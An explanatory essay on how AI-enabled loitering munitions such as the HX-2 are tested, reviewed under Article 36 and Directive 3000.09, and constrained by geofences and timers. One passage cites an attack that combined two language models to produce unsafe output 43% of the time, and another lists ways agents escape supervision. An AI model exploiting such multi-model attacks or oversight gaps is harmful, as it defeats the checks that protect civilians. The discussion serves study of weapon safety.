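A recogniser's error rate is usually measured per image, which doesn't directly give the risk per encounter, because a munition's camera films each vehicle in many images. Suppose the recogniser mistakes a bus for a tank in one frame out of 1,000, and the camera films the bus for four seconds at 25 frames a second. If a single mistaken frame were enough to trigger an attack, and errors in different frames were independent, the chance of attacking the bus would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. The real figure would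 be lower because neighbouring frames resemble each other, and developers can reduce it further by requiring agreement across several frames.

A component test also leaves out the rest of the weapon. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* describes a scheme from the Pentagon's former Joint AI Center with four types of testing: the algorithm, the algorithm together with its human users, the integrated system, and real users in real scenarios. Faults can appear at any of these levels. When a Ukrainian unit tried out the HX-2, a German loitering munition with AI target recognition, only 25% of the drones launched, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Militarnyi's *WELT* recounts. Bloomberg's sources blamed the catapult, a kind of fault that testing the algorithm on images could not have revealed.

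### Simulation

In a simulation, software generates what the munition's camera would see, feeds it to the real recogniser and flight software, and moves a virtual munition according to their output. Testers can put a school bus next to a tank a thousand times without endangering anyone, and can change the light while keeping everything else the same. Simulation is also attractive because there are so many combinations to test. The coverage table for the example's box still had 4,800 combinations after the commander had fixed the terrain and weather, and half of them involved civilian vehicles. Testing each of those 2,400 combinations 300 times would take 720,000 encounters.

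The value of such results is disputed. In March 2026, states at the GGE were discussing a draft that referred to testing with "realistic simulations". *Box IV* (2026), a statement to that meeting by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, warned that these simulations could give only indications of how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and that more complex weapons "could not reliably be tested in this way". The ICRC's 2019 experts' report says that building an accurate simulation requires knowing all the critical scenarios and how to recreate them, and that simulations generally cannot replicate the real world even for simple tasks. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* prefers data from actual conditions when the risks of deploying a weapon are especially high.

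The campaigners are right to worry, but determinism is a poor dividing line, because a trained recogniser with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same input, just as a deterministic program always does. How much testing can prove depends more on whether the simulator can reproduce what the sensor will receive. For a weapon like the Harpy, which homes on radar signals, engineers can generate fairly faithful signals. For a camera, they have to render mud, glare, torn netting and tractors with improvised parts welded on.

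Simulation is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If the virtual munition attacks a virtual bus, testers can park a real bus in the same light and check whether the fault also occurs outside the simulator. If it passes a million virtual buses without a mistake, the rule of three puts its failure rate in the simulator below 3 in a million, but this doesn't measure how the simulator differs from a real road in winter. Testers can estimate that difference by flying live trials, recreating each one in the simulator and comparing the results. Their confidence in the simulator then depends on how many live trials they have flown, which limits how far simulation can replace live testing.

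### Live trials and the HX-2

The HX-2, made by the German company Helsing, has the most informative published results for a recent AI-equipped munition. In a secret trial at Munster, Germany, in October 2025, all 17 drones launched reportedly hit their targets, according to Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. The US Army flew the HX-2 17 times at an exercise in Lithuania in May 2026, with 15 hits and two near misses, according to Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*. At the front in Ukraine, it hit in only five of 14 cases, according to a Ukrainian document that the newspaper Welt obtained and Militarnyi summarised.

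DroneXL (2026) reports that a rival munition, Stark's Virtus, hit nothing in four early attempts with British and German forces, and that one drone missed by more than 150 metres. According to The Jerusalem Post, two of the misses happened at an exercise in Kenya, where a battery also caught fire on impact.

| Trial | Hits | Range of true hit rates compatible with the result (95%) |
|---|---|---|
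| HX-2, Munster, October 2025 | 17 of 17 | 80% to 100% |
| HX-2, Lithuania, May 2026 | 15 of 17 | 64% to 99% |
| HX-2, Ukrainian front | 5 of 14 | 13% to 65% |
| Virtus, with British and German forces | 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% |

The ranges are wide because the trials were small. Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment of its wartime performance (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). That is fair for the exact hit rate, but 14 flights are enough to show a difference between Munster and Ukraine. If the drone were equally likely to hit in both places, a gap this large in that direction would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 times. If the figures are accurate, something about the front made the drone perform worse.

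The sources disagree about what that was. Welt's investigation blamed mostly technical problems, including unstable video and limited target acquisition, and not Russian air defences. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* says the Ukrainian document blamed Russian jamming. The drones may also have differed. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* describes a German military presentation, obtained by Bloomberg, according to which some drones in the field trials lacked the AI components for terminal guidance and visual target acquisition. Kyiv Post reports that Helsing said it was unaware of the presentation and rejected many of the findings. The company says the drone hit its target close to 100% of the time in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

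All these figures measure hits on intended targets, not encounters with civilian vehicles, so they put no bound on the rate of wrongful engagements. The crew that DW visited also confirmed each target before the HX-2 flew on by itself, and the crew's commander said the system could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed. A munition that chose its own targets would need separate trials, with tractors, buses and wrecks on the range.

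Official tests can have the same gap. In mid-November 2026, the HX-2 and the Virtus both passed live-fire tests at Meppen, in north-west Germany. According to the German procurement office, quoted in Wiegold (2026), *Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch in diesem Jahr*, the drones had to show that they reliably hit given targets and that the warhead then worked properly. The office's account does not include the number of shots.

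A demonstration proves even less than a small trial. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that bombed a target it chose itself with the help of a human-drawn map. The strike shows that such an attack is possible, but one success in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%.

### Trials against an opponent

At Munster and Meppen the munitions attacked set targets. An operational trial goes further by giving the weapon to soldiers and adding an opponent who is trying to beat it. *Counter-drone crucible* (Elliott, 2026) describes a phase of simulated engagements between US soldiers and British paratroopers during Project Flytrap, the exercise in Lithuania, which tested defences against drones in particular. The US Army's chief technology officer said the HX-2 could find and track targets "even under jamming",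 which is a harder test than a range without jamming. But he also said Helsing was there "in force with their hardware and software engineers", according to UNITED24 Media. A unit with the maker's engineers beside it may get better results than an ordinary unit would on its own.

The rule of three assumes that trials are random draws from the situations the weapon will meet, but an enemy picks those situations. Suppose one camouflage pattern in 10,000 hides a tank from the recogniser. In 3,000 random trials, testers would have about a 26% chance of trying that pattern at least once. An enemy who discovers it can paint it on every tank, raising the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 100% without any change to the munition.

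Deception of this kind can also endanger civilians. If the enemy disguises tanks as lorries, the army will be tempted to loosen the recogniser's criteria to catch them, and the weapon will then attack more real lorries.

Testers can ask a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to look for such weaknesses. Its trials are deliberately unrepresentative, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The useful results are how long the team took to find a weakness and what it needed to do so. A weakness that took six weeks and a copy of the software to find is less worrying than one that a few soldiers found in an afternoon with a cardboard box. But a red team works for only a few weeks and under safety rules, so it may miss weaknesses that an enemy could find over the course of a war.

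An enemy can make a lot of progress quickly. Hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026) reports that Lancet and Molniya drones were long among Russia's most effective tactical weapons near the front. Ukraine's general staff said that its forces stopped 7,225 of 7,947 of them, almost 91%, in the week to 4 November 2026. This is Ukraine's own count, and it measures interception, not deception of a recogniser. But a Russian planner who still relied on an old hit rate would be badly wrong.

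### The operating envelope

Test results hold only for conditions like those of the test, so testers should report the conditions along with the score. The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which tests have shown that a system performs acceptably. For the munition in the example, it might be farmland and forest edge, in dry weather or rain, in full daylight, from 200 to 800 metres up, against 20 types of vehicle.

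Even a few encounters outside the tested conditions can greatly raise the upper bound on a mission's failure rate. Suppose 300 encounters without a failure put the rate below 1% in daylight, but a tenth of the mission's encounters happen after dusk, when nobody has tested the munition. Without an assumption about dusk, the failure rate for those encounters could be as high as 100%, so the bound for the mission is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11%. The real rate may be far lower, but the tests do not show it. If the commander ends the mission before sunset, the bound returns to 1%.

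Makers of self-driving cars already work this way. They list the weather, types of road and speeds they designed the car for, then draw test scenarios from that list. Richard and colleagues think military testers could borrow the method, but they warn that a contested battlefield is much harder to describe in advance than a road. The ICRC notes that air and sea are generally less complex than land, which is one reason autopilots are easier to make predictable than self-driving cars. It also recommends limits on the time and area of operation, which reduce a weapon's exposure to changing conditions.

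An operating envelope also cannot make a weapon fully predictable. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is knowing what it will do in particular circumstances and with what effects. Testing can measure reliability, but to predict a munition's effects, the user also needs to know what is in the area where it is allowed to operate on the day it is used.

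### Testing again after each change

A software update can repair one fault and introduce another, so results from the old version no longer count towards the number of trials, n. If 3,000 encounters showed that version 4 had a wrongful-engagement rate below 1 in 1,000, that result does not carry over to version 5. The usual compromise is regression testing, in which developers rerun stored images and simulated scenarios and look for cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. This takes few resources and catches many accidentally introduced faults, but only in the stored situations.

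Live trials take much longer. At 50 encounters a day, 3,000 would take two months, and the enemy may have changed its jamming by then. Helsing told DW that it was adapting the HX-2 to constantly changing electronic warfare measures. Wiegold writes that neither the HX-2 nor the Virtus is fully developed, that the German ministry's agreement with industry includes further development, and that procurement, testing and training are running in parallel. The overall qualification was still unfinished when both munitions passed at Meppen.

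Repeated testing can also mislead. Suppose a munition has a true wrongful-engagement rate of 1% and passes a trial if it gets through 300 encounters without a mistake. It has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer makes a useless change after every failure and tries again, up to ten times, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 40%. The report on the final trial would show no mistakes, so buyers should ask how many times the weapon failed and what changed between trials. Engineers are supposed to fix the faults that trials reveal, and the Virtus may well have improved since its four misses. To show that it has, the developer should freeze the design and then run a number of new trials set in advance.

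*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that armies should repeat some tests whenever a weapon goes to a new environment, and should decide when accumulated changes amount to a new weapon. It also supports gradual fielding, in which an army certifies some functions while it continues to test others, much as hospitals give trainee doctors more freedom step by step. The example's munition could start by attacking only targets that an operator had confirmed. The army would learn from each proposed target the operator rejected, without the mistake harming a civilian.

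### Learning systems, swarms and agents

So far the munition's recogniser has had fixed parameters. If it kept learning during the mission, then after two hours the munition would no longer be the one the testers had approved. The simplest remedy is to freeze the parameters before testing and treat any further learning as an update.

Swarms present a different problem because munitions that share information and divide up targets can behave in ways that none of them shows alone. The ICRC expects their interaction to increase complexity immensely. Ten munitions that can each be in five states have nearly 10 million joint states. A test flight of 20 munitions that share a recogniser and exchange data is also statistically closer to one trial than to 20, because if one makes a mistake, the others can all make it too.

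Agents built on language models are the hardest systems to test. They pursue a goal over many steps, use software tools and keep a memory. Armed forces are buying them to help run operations. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, promising "rigorous testing". Its agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They found that established testing methods rely on eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents.

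| Established methods assume that | An agent weakens this because |
|---|---|
| testers can describe the possible behaviour and divide it into classes | it puts together new actions as it works |
| testers know the kinds of input in advance | it chooses which sources to consult |
| the set of connected systems stays the same | it can gain tools and subagents after certification |
| repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | each step affects the next, and memory can link one run to another |
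| results remain valid until somebody declares a change | its memory can alter its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| the objective stays the same | it reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | its parts pass each other text that no specification covers |
| a person can supervise the system | it may work too fast and too opaquely for the person to follow |

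The rule of three depends on the fourth assumption, about independent trials. The seventh, about parts and wholes, allows testers to judge a whole system from tests of its components. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two language models. Each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but together they produced unsafe output 43% of the time.

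Their paper concerns command systems, not munitions, and it leaves out conventional machine learning such as the recogniser in the example. The researchers ran no tests of their own and could not see classified practice, so most of their argument is inferred from what agents are like and what the methods require. But one mission can use both kinds of system. If an agent proposed the box and the two hours, even a thoroughly tested munition could end up in the wrong place.

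Testers can still support narrower claims. Richard and colleagues recommend confining the agent to a specific role, judging the steps it took as well as its final answer, and running the same task many times to see how much the results vary. An army could also keep a frozen copy of the agent as certified and periodically run it on a sample of live inputs to see how far the agent in service has drifted from it. Where nobody can produce evidence, the researchers want a named person to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty and defined conditions under which the old evidence is no longer valid.

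### What a proof can cover

Formal verification proves that software obeys a rule for every possible input, rather than testing a sample of inputs. For the munition, the rule might be that the warhead never arms while the computed position is outside the geofence or after the clock has passed two hours. Engineers describe the controller mathematically as a set of states and the steps between them, and a program checks that no sequence of steps leads to a state that breaks the rule. This is feasible for a small controller, and it gives a certainty that no number of test flights could.

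A runtime check applies the same idea while the weapon is operating. A simple program runs between the recogniser and the warhead and blocks any attack that breaks a rule, whatever score the recogniser has given. Richard and colleagues describe a two-stage version for agents, in which engineers formally verify a policy before deployment and software then compares each proposed action with it. The proof takes more work than a comparison, but engineers do it only once. Runtime checks suit systems that are too complicated to verify whole, because engineers only have to verify the simple program that can block an attack.

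Both methods depend on the information they receive. The geofence proof covers only the position the munition computes, so if the enemy feeds it a false satellite signal, it can arm five kilometres outside the box without breaking the rule. Engineers can likewise prove that the munition never attacks an object that scores below 0.9, but not that it never attacks a bus. Such a proof would need a mathematical definition of which arrangements of pixels are buses, and developers used machine learning because nobody can write one.

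## Who decides that a weapon is ready for use?

Someone has to decide whether a weapon's test results are good enough. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three American processes that are all called review. Lawyers ask whether the armed forces could use the weapon lawfully. Senior officials ask whether an autonomous weapon meets the Pentagon's own policy. Testers establish what the weapon can do, and the other two groups depend on their evidence. A fourth decision, whether to buy the weapon and on what terms, affects how much of that evidence anyone sees.

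### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this requirement is one of the few rules of international humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war. According to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, reviewers can watch a demonstration of the weapon, or study the plans for using it and reports by its manufacturer, scientists and doctors.

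The protocol binds only its parties, and the United States is not one of them. The Pentagon holds that customary law imposes no duty to review weapons either, because it sees too little evidence that states carry out reviews out of legal obligation. The ICRC thinks the duty arguably applies to every state. The Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025) explains that the United States has still reviewed its weapons since 1974 as a matter of policy. Only a minority of the protocol's parties are publicly known to have standing review procedures. The protocol does not require states to publish their reviews, so nobody can say how many they carry out or how often a weapon fails one.

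American reviewers first ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* takes these questions from the Pentagon's law of war manual. If the weapon passes, reviewers consider restrictions on its use and may recommend training or rules of engagement.

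For the munition in the 10 km by 10 km box, the first and third questions are easy, because explosive warheads that destroy armoured vehicles are not new. The second depends on test data, and the law sets no acceptable error rate. The share of civilian vehicles among the munition's targets depends on the traffic, so the same weapon could be indefensible beside a busy road and reasonable on an empty stretch of front. A legal opinion that simply approved or rejected the weapon type would therefore be wrong in some places. A useful one would attach conditions, such as use only in daylight and a maximum density of civilian traffic, and someone would have to make sure the commander receives them.

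To set those conditions, lawyers have to read a test report much as a statistician would. They need to know how many of the encounters involved civilian vehicles, how many different vehicles were used, and how many earlier versions failed.

### When an update makes a new weapon

At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers worked through a case in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise the tanks. Developers can retrain the recognition software on pictures of tanks with tyres, perhaps within hours, which raises the question of whether the retrained weapon needs a new legal review.

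Under US Army rules, a modification to a fielded weapon invalidates the original legal opinion if it substantially alters the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The retrained munition has the same intended use as before, but its effects may differ. A recogniser that has learned to accept tyres might also accept a farm trailer loaded with them. A lawyer cannot find that out from a description of the update, so somebody has to run the new version on stored images of trailers first. Whether the law requires a new review therefore depends on the result of this test, but under a strict reading of the procedure, nobody has yet had a reason to order it.

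Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a system can take longer than its developer needs to produce the next version. If a full trial takes 60 days and the developer releases a version every two weeks, four newer versions will exist by the time the first has passed.

At present a single office of Army lawyers in the Pentagon handles these reviews. The two US Army lawyers who wrote up the tyre case call this a single point of failure and suggest three ways to speed up reviews. Unit lawyers could do a preliminary review and leave final approval to a higher level. Headquarters could review a base system once and let lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications to it. A new board could rank urgent cases, using software to help sort them. The Lieber Institute's article on drones also proposes moving reviews closer to the front line.

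The second suggestion seems the most promising, as long as the original review specifies which changes local lawyers may approve. For example, it could let them approve new images of vehicle types already on the list once the update has passed a regression test, but require headquarters to review any new type of target. Without such rules or a test set, a front-line lawyer would have little basis for refusing an update that a commander wants that night.

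Reviewers can check updates one at a time, but a weapon that kept learning during a mission would have no fixed version to review. Lundgren and Wood think such systems almost certainly could not undergo the testing that the law requires before a weapon is fielded.

Networks raise a different problem, because a munition may attack a vehicle that another drone's camera has identified. An error in the camera's software can then lead the munition to hit the wrong target, even though nobody bought the camera as a weapon. CSIS would treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system, which would bring it under review. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on reviews of cyber weapons for criteria on which AI tools should be reviewed and when a tool that learns should be reviewed again. A workable test might be whether the tool's output can lead to an attack without anyone checking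 it independently. The camera in this example needs a review under that test, but it may not need one if it instead feeds a map that analysts verify.

### Directive 3000.09 step by step

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems dates from 2012, and the department last revised it in January 2023. Its senior review comes on top of the legal review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* names the officials who conduct it. A new weapon goes through the process roughly as follows:

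1. Officials decide what kind of weapon it is. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, mines, or munitions that an operator guides by hand.
2. If the weapon needs senior review, three people must approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
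3. Testers must show that it works as expected against an enemy who adapts, that it stays within the limits its commander intended, and that it is robust enough to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failure. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls readily.
4. Before the armed forces field it, three people must approve it again. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.
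5. If the system's operating state later changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must check again that it keeps its safety features and works as intended.

A working group that includes the Pentagon's general counsel and its test director advises the senior officials.

The U.S. Department of Defense text of 2023 exempts some weapons from senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode; supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that leave little time to respond; and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment. The munition in the example fits none of these exemptions, so it would need both approvals. It would need neither if its designers removed the autonomous mode and had an operator pick every target. This gives developers a reason to keep a person in the loop, but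 the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is hard to enforce. Just Security describes weapons that can technically act autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how crews use them.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not remove the legal review or the testing requirements. Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell it about waivers, in a provision of the 2026 defence act reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Congress has also since required the Pentagon to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

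There is almost no public evidence on how well the senior review works. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The outlet inferred that either no programme had met the conditions for review or some had received waivers. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon repeatedly over several months whether any weapon had been through the review, and the Pentagon did not answer. Outsiders cannot tell whether the officials have ever turned a weapon down.

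### A rewrite with no published result

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the text every year after that. On 23 September Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 senior review as current, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

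The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for faster adoption. It also orders testing, evaluation, validation and verification, calls for standard methods for these within 120 days, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A new directive could emphasise either faster adoption or these checks. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, asking how the department would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. His letter stressed the danger that a faulty weapon would pose to nearby American troops and allies.

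Congress may take part of the decision away from the Pentagon. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A defence secretary could then no longer change the review requirement by rewriting a directive, because only Congress can change a statute. The draft would also require weapons to record their target selection data and logic, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses, which would give later reviewers information they now lack. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, but would require that systems allow human supervision and include some way to intervene or terminate. The munition in the example might not pass, because nobody supervises it after launch.

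### Britain and Australia

Britain is a party to the protocol, so Article 36 binds it. Its defence ministry also has rules for AI throughout defence, not just in weapons, in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the publication's standard is "appropriate human oversight". Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer accountable for the responsible use of AI.

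The American directive names particular officials for a narrow class of weapons, while the British rules spread responsibility over a much wider range of software. The British approach is better suited to the networked camera, which may not count as a weapon under the American directive. The American approach makes it easier for people allowed to see the file to identify who approved a particular munition.

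Australia, another party, has described to the GGE a "system of control" in which legal review is one of many overlapping checks, running from design and testing to training and rules of engagement. The Cove calls Australia's position in those talks permissive in form and notes that it did not join the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. In a layered system, a later check may catch what an earlier one missed, but each person in the chain can also assume that someone else has checked details such as the error rate for tractors.

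### Who tests the testers' work

All these approvals depend on honest test reports, which are best written by someone other than the people who want the weapon. So in 1983 Congress created the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The armed services run most trials themselves, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes, watches the trials and reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

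In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and said its work was redundant. The Arms Control Association reports that the administration's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The same Senate draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries.

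The services can still test weapons without a large central office, but the cuts leave fewer independent people to ask whether the test range had any civilian vehicles on it, or how many versions failed before the one in the report. No public study has yet traced a faulty weapon to the cuts. Such a link would be hard to find, because the office's main job is to raise objections early enough to make a difference.

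Another part of that draft, though, could weaken independence more directly. It would create a robotics command whose commander would be the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The Pentagon is separately setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and that its planners are seeking acquisition authorities from Congress. According to their memo, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A commander whose mission is to build unmanned weapons rapidly would have good access to test ranges and to soldiers with recent experience, but would also be evaluating their own work.

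### What a contract can require

By the time a finished weapon reaches lawyers and senior officials, refusing it means discarding years of work. A buyer has more influence earlier, when writing the requirements and the contract. If the requirement for the munition gives only a hit rate against tanks, the maker will optimise and test it for that. A better requirement would also set a maximum rate of wrongful engagements and the number of civilian encounters that testing must include to show the munition meets it.

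The contract also determines what evidence the buyer can demand. An army can ask for the record of the training data, including its known gaps, and for the results of every trial, including those the weapon failed. It can reserve the right to test with images the maker has never seen. It can agree in advance which updates need only a regression test, which need new trials, and who pays for them. These terms are much harder to get after signing, when the supplier may be the only company able to maintain the software. Congress has taken some steps toward this. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the 2026 defence act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, and guidelines for buying future ones.

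Under a contract rule in Trump's memorandum, suppliers must not be able to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban on unapproved changes is good for readiness, because a supplier that updates a model without telling the government makes the old test results unreliable. It is also a big change for companies used to updating their products whenever they like.

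Wood and Hamilton propose placing reviewers inside defence firms as legal and operational advisers, to give advice when the firm wants it. Engineers would then learn early if a design choice would cause problems, and reviewers would already know the system when it came up for approval. Wood and Hamilton do not think reducing paperwork can do the same, because machine-learning systems would still be difficult to test quickly. But advisers who helped shape a weapon may find it difficult to see its faults, so somebody else should make the final decision.

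Armies increasingly combine development, testing and purchase. Germany bought its two new loitering munitions while testing and further development were still under way. That gets weapons to crews sooner, but the ministry commits money and plans to a weapon before its testers finish.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to make part of this decision itself. It was one of four firms the Pentagon had engaged in 2025 to build AI agents. Early in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions, and it labelled the company a supply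 chain risk.

Anthropic's argument about weapons was largely about readiness. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might prove important to national defence, but that today's frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. A developer has some claim to be heard on this because it knows how the model was built and has seen it fail in ways the buyer has not. The buyer also usually cannot inspect the training data.

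The government's case is about who has the authority to decide. It argues that a company that prohibits certain uses of its system is setting limits on national defence without answering to voters or to the chain of command. "Fully autonomous weapon" has no agreed definition, so someone would have to interpret the restriction, possibly during a war. The armed forces already have lawyers, testers and a directive for judging weapons. Commanders also cannot make plans that depend on a system its maker might withdraw.

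The June memorandum made the government's view general policy. It directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its principles, and allows exceptions of up to a year. An AI company can no longer withdraw a deployed model from military use on its own, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. Anthropic had sued the Pentagon, and the early rulings were split. The Next Web described the feud as still ongoing in June.

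The dispute involves a supplier's power to refuse to provide a model for a use before anyone depends on it, and its separate power to switch the model off afterwards. The case against switching it off is strong, because a sudden withdrawal could get people killed. A supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can still warn the government and offer a correction, but the government then has to act on it.

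A supplier's refusal in advance is harder to judge. If a company loses business whenever it admits that its product is unreliable, other companies will learn to keep quiet, and reviewers will lose a source of information. But a supplier's opinion is a poor substitute for a test. Companies can be too cautious about their reputation or too eager for a sale, and if one refuses, a rival may supply a worse model. Reviewers need trials to establish whether a particular model is reliable enough for a particular weapon, because a contract that permits or forbids every use does not show this.

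### The cost of waiting

The military argument for speed is that soldiers die during long reviews. A spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Drones account for around 70% of confirmed Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to the Lieber Institute's drone article. Both sides there adapt their equipment within days, so an army that waited months for each update would face opponents who had changed their equipment many times in the meantime.

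The argument is strongest for defences against incoming drones, because people on bases are exposed until those defences are in place. But supervised defences of that kind are already exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in other urgent cases. No weapon had been required to go through the review by 2019, so it is unclear how much delay it has caused. It may have discouraged some developers from proposing autonomous weapons at all, though this can't be confirmed from the public record. Hegseth's counter-drone orders targeted the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding equipment, which are a different source of delay.

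The tyre case illustrates where speed matters most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army sends out 10 munitions a day and each one meets a tank with tyres on it. The old recogniser finds 20% of these tanks and the retrained one finds 95%, so each day of waiting spares the enemy 7.5 tanks. A two-day regression test would spare 15 tanks, and a full trial of 60 days would spare 450 that the army's own soldiers would have to face.

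Suppose the update has a fault that gives each mission a 5% chance of ending in an attack on a civilian vehicle. At 10 missions a day, that means an average of one wrongful attack every two days, or 30 in the time a full trial would take. The two-day test would catch the fault at a small fraction of the full trial's cost if it shows up on stored images of farm trailers, but would miss it if it appears only in conditions that the stored images don't cover.

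On these numbers, speed is a good reason not to run a complete new trial for every update, but a poor reason to skip a quick check. An army could field the update after the regression test and restrict it to areas with little civilian traffic while the longer trial continues. The faster update mostly benefits the army's own soldiers, while the people in the trailers bear much of the remaining risk and have no part in the decision. Their safety depends heavily on how tightly the commander restricts the area.

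## How do limits on area, time and targets reduce risk?

Just before a mission, a commander can still decide where a munition searches, for how long, for which vehicles and how many times it may attack, even though it is too late to make its target recognition more accurate. Each of these limits needs a mechanism to enforce it, and that mechanism can fail.

### Geofences

To enforce a geofence, the munition must determine its position, store the boundary and have a rule for what to do at the boundary. It calculates its position from satellite navigation signals, from inertial sensors that measure its acceleration and rotation, or from both. Several times a second, software compares the position with the boundary. For a square, this takes four comparisons, one for each side. For an irregular area, the software can draw an imaginary line outwards from the position and count how often it crosses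 the boundary. An odd number of crossings means the position is inside.

The software also has to check the target's position, because a munition inside the box can detect and dive on a vehicle outside it. The software estimates that position from the munition's height and the angle of its camera. If the munition is 400 metres above flat ground and the camera points 20 degrees below the horizon, a vehicle in the centre of the picture is about 1,100 metres ahead. An error of one degree in the angle shifts the estimate by about 60 metres. Planners therefore have to leave a margin between the edge of the box and anything they want to protect, large enough to cover this error, the blast and the distance a vehicle could drive during the dive.

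Enemies often jam satellite signals. A munition that loses them can navigate with its inertial sensors, but small measurement errors add up. Suppose the position error could grow by up to one kilometre an hour. The software can pull the boundary inwards at the same rate, so the 10 km by 10 km box shrinks to 9 km by 9 km after half an hour without a signal and to 8 km by 8 km after an hour. The search area is then 36% smaller, but the munition stays inside the original box.

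A false satellite signal is more dangerous than a lost one because the software won't shrink the box if the signal appears valid. Comparing the satellite position with the inertial one will catch a sudden jump but may miss a false signal that drifts slowly.

Designers also have to decide what the munition should do when it no longer has a usable estimate of its position. The usual fail-safes all have drawbacks. The munition cannot reliably return without that estimate. If it self-destructs, fragments fall on whatever is below, and if it disarms itself and lands, someone may find the warhead. The best choice depends on what lies under the route, so planners should be able to set the fail-safe for each mission.

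### Timers

The simplest time limit is the munition's fuel or battery, but it is a loose one. If the commander intends a two-hour search and the munition has enough energy for three, it could search for an extra hour and then come down with its warhead intact. Designers can add a timer that disarms the warhead after two hours. A safer circuit allows the warhead to be armed only while the timer keeps signalling that time remains. A broken timer then leaves the warhead disarmed, whereas it would leave the warhead armed if the timer had to send a command to disarm it.

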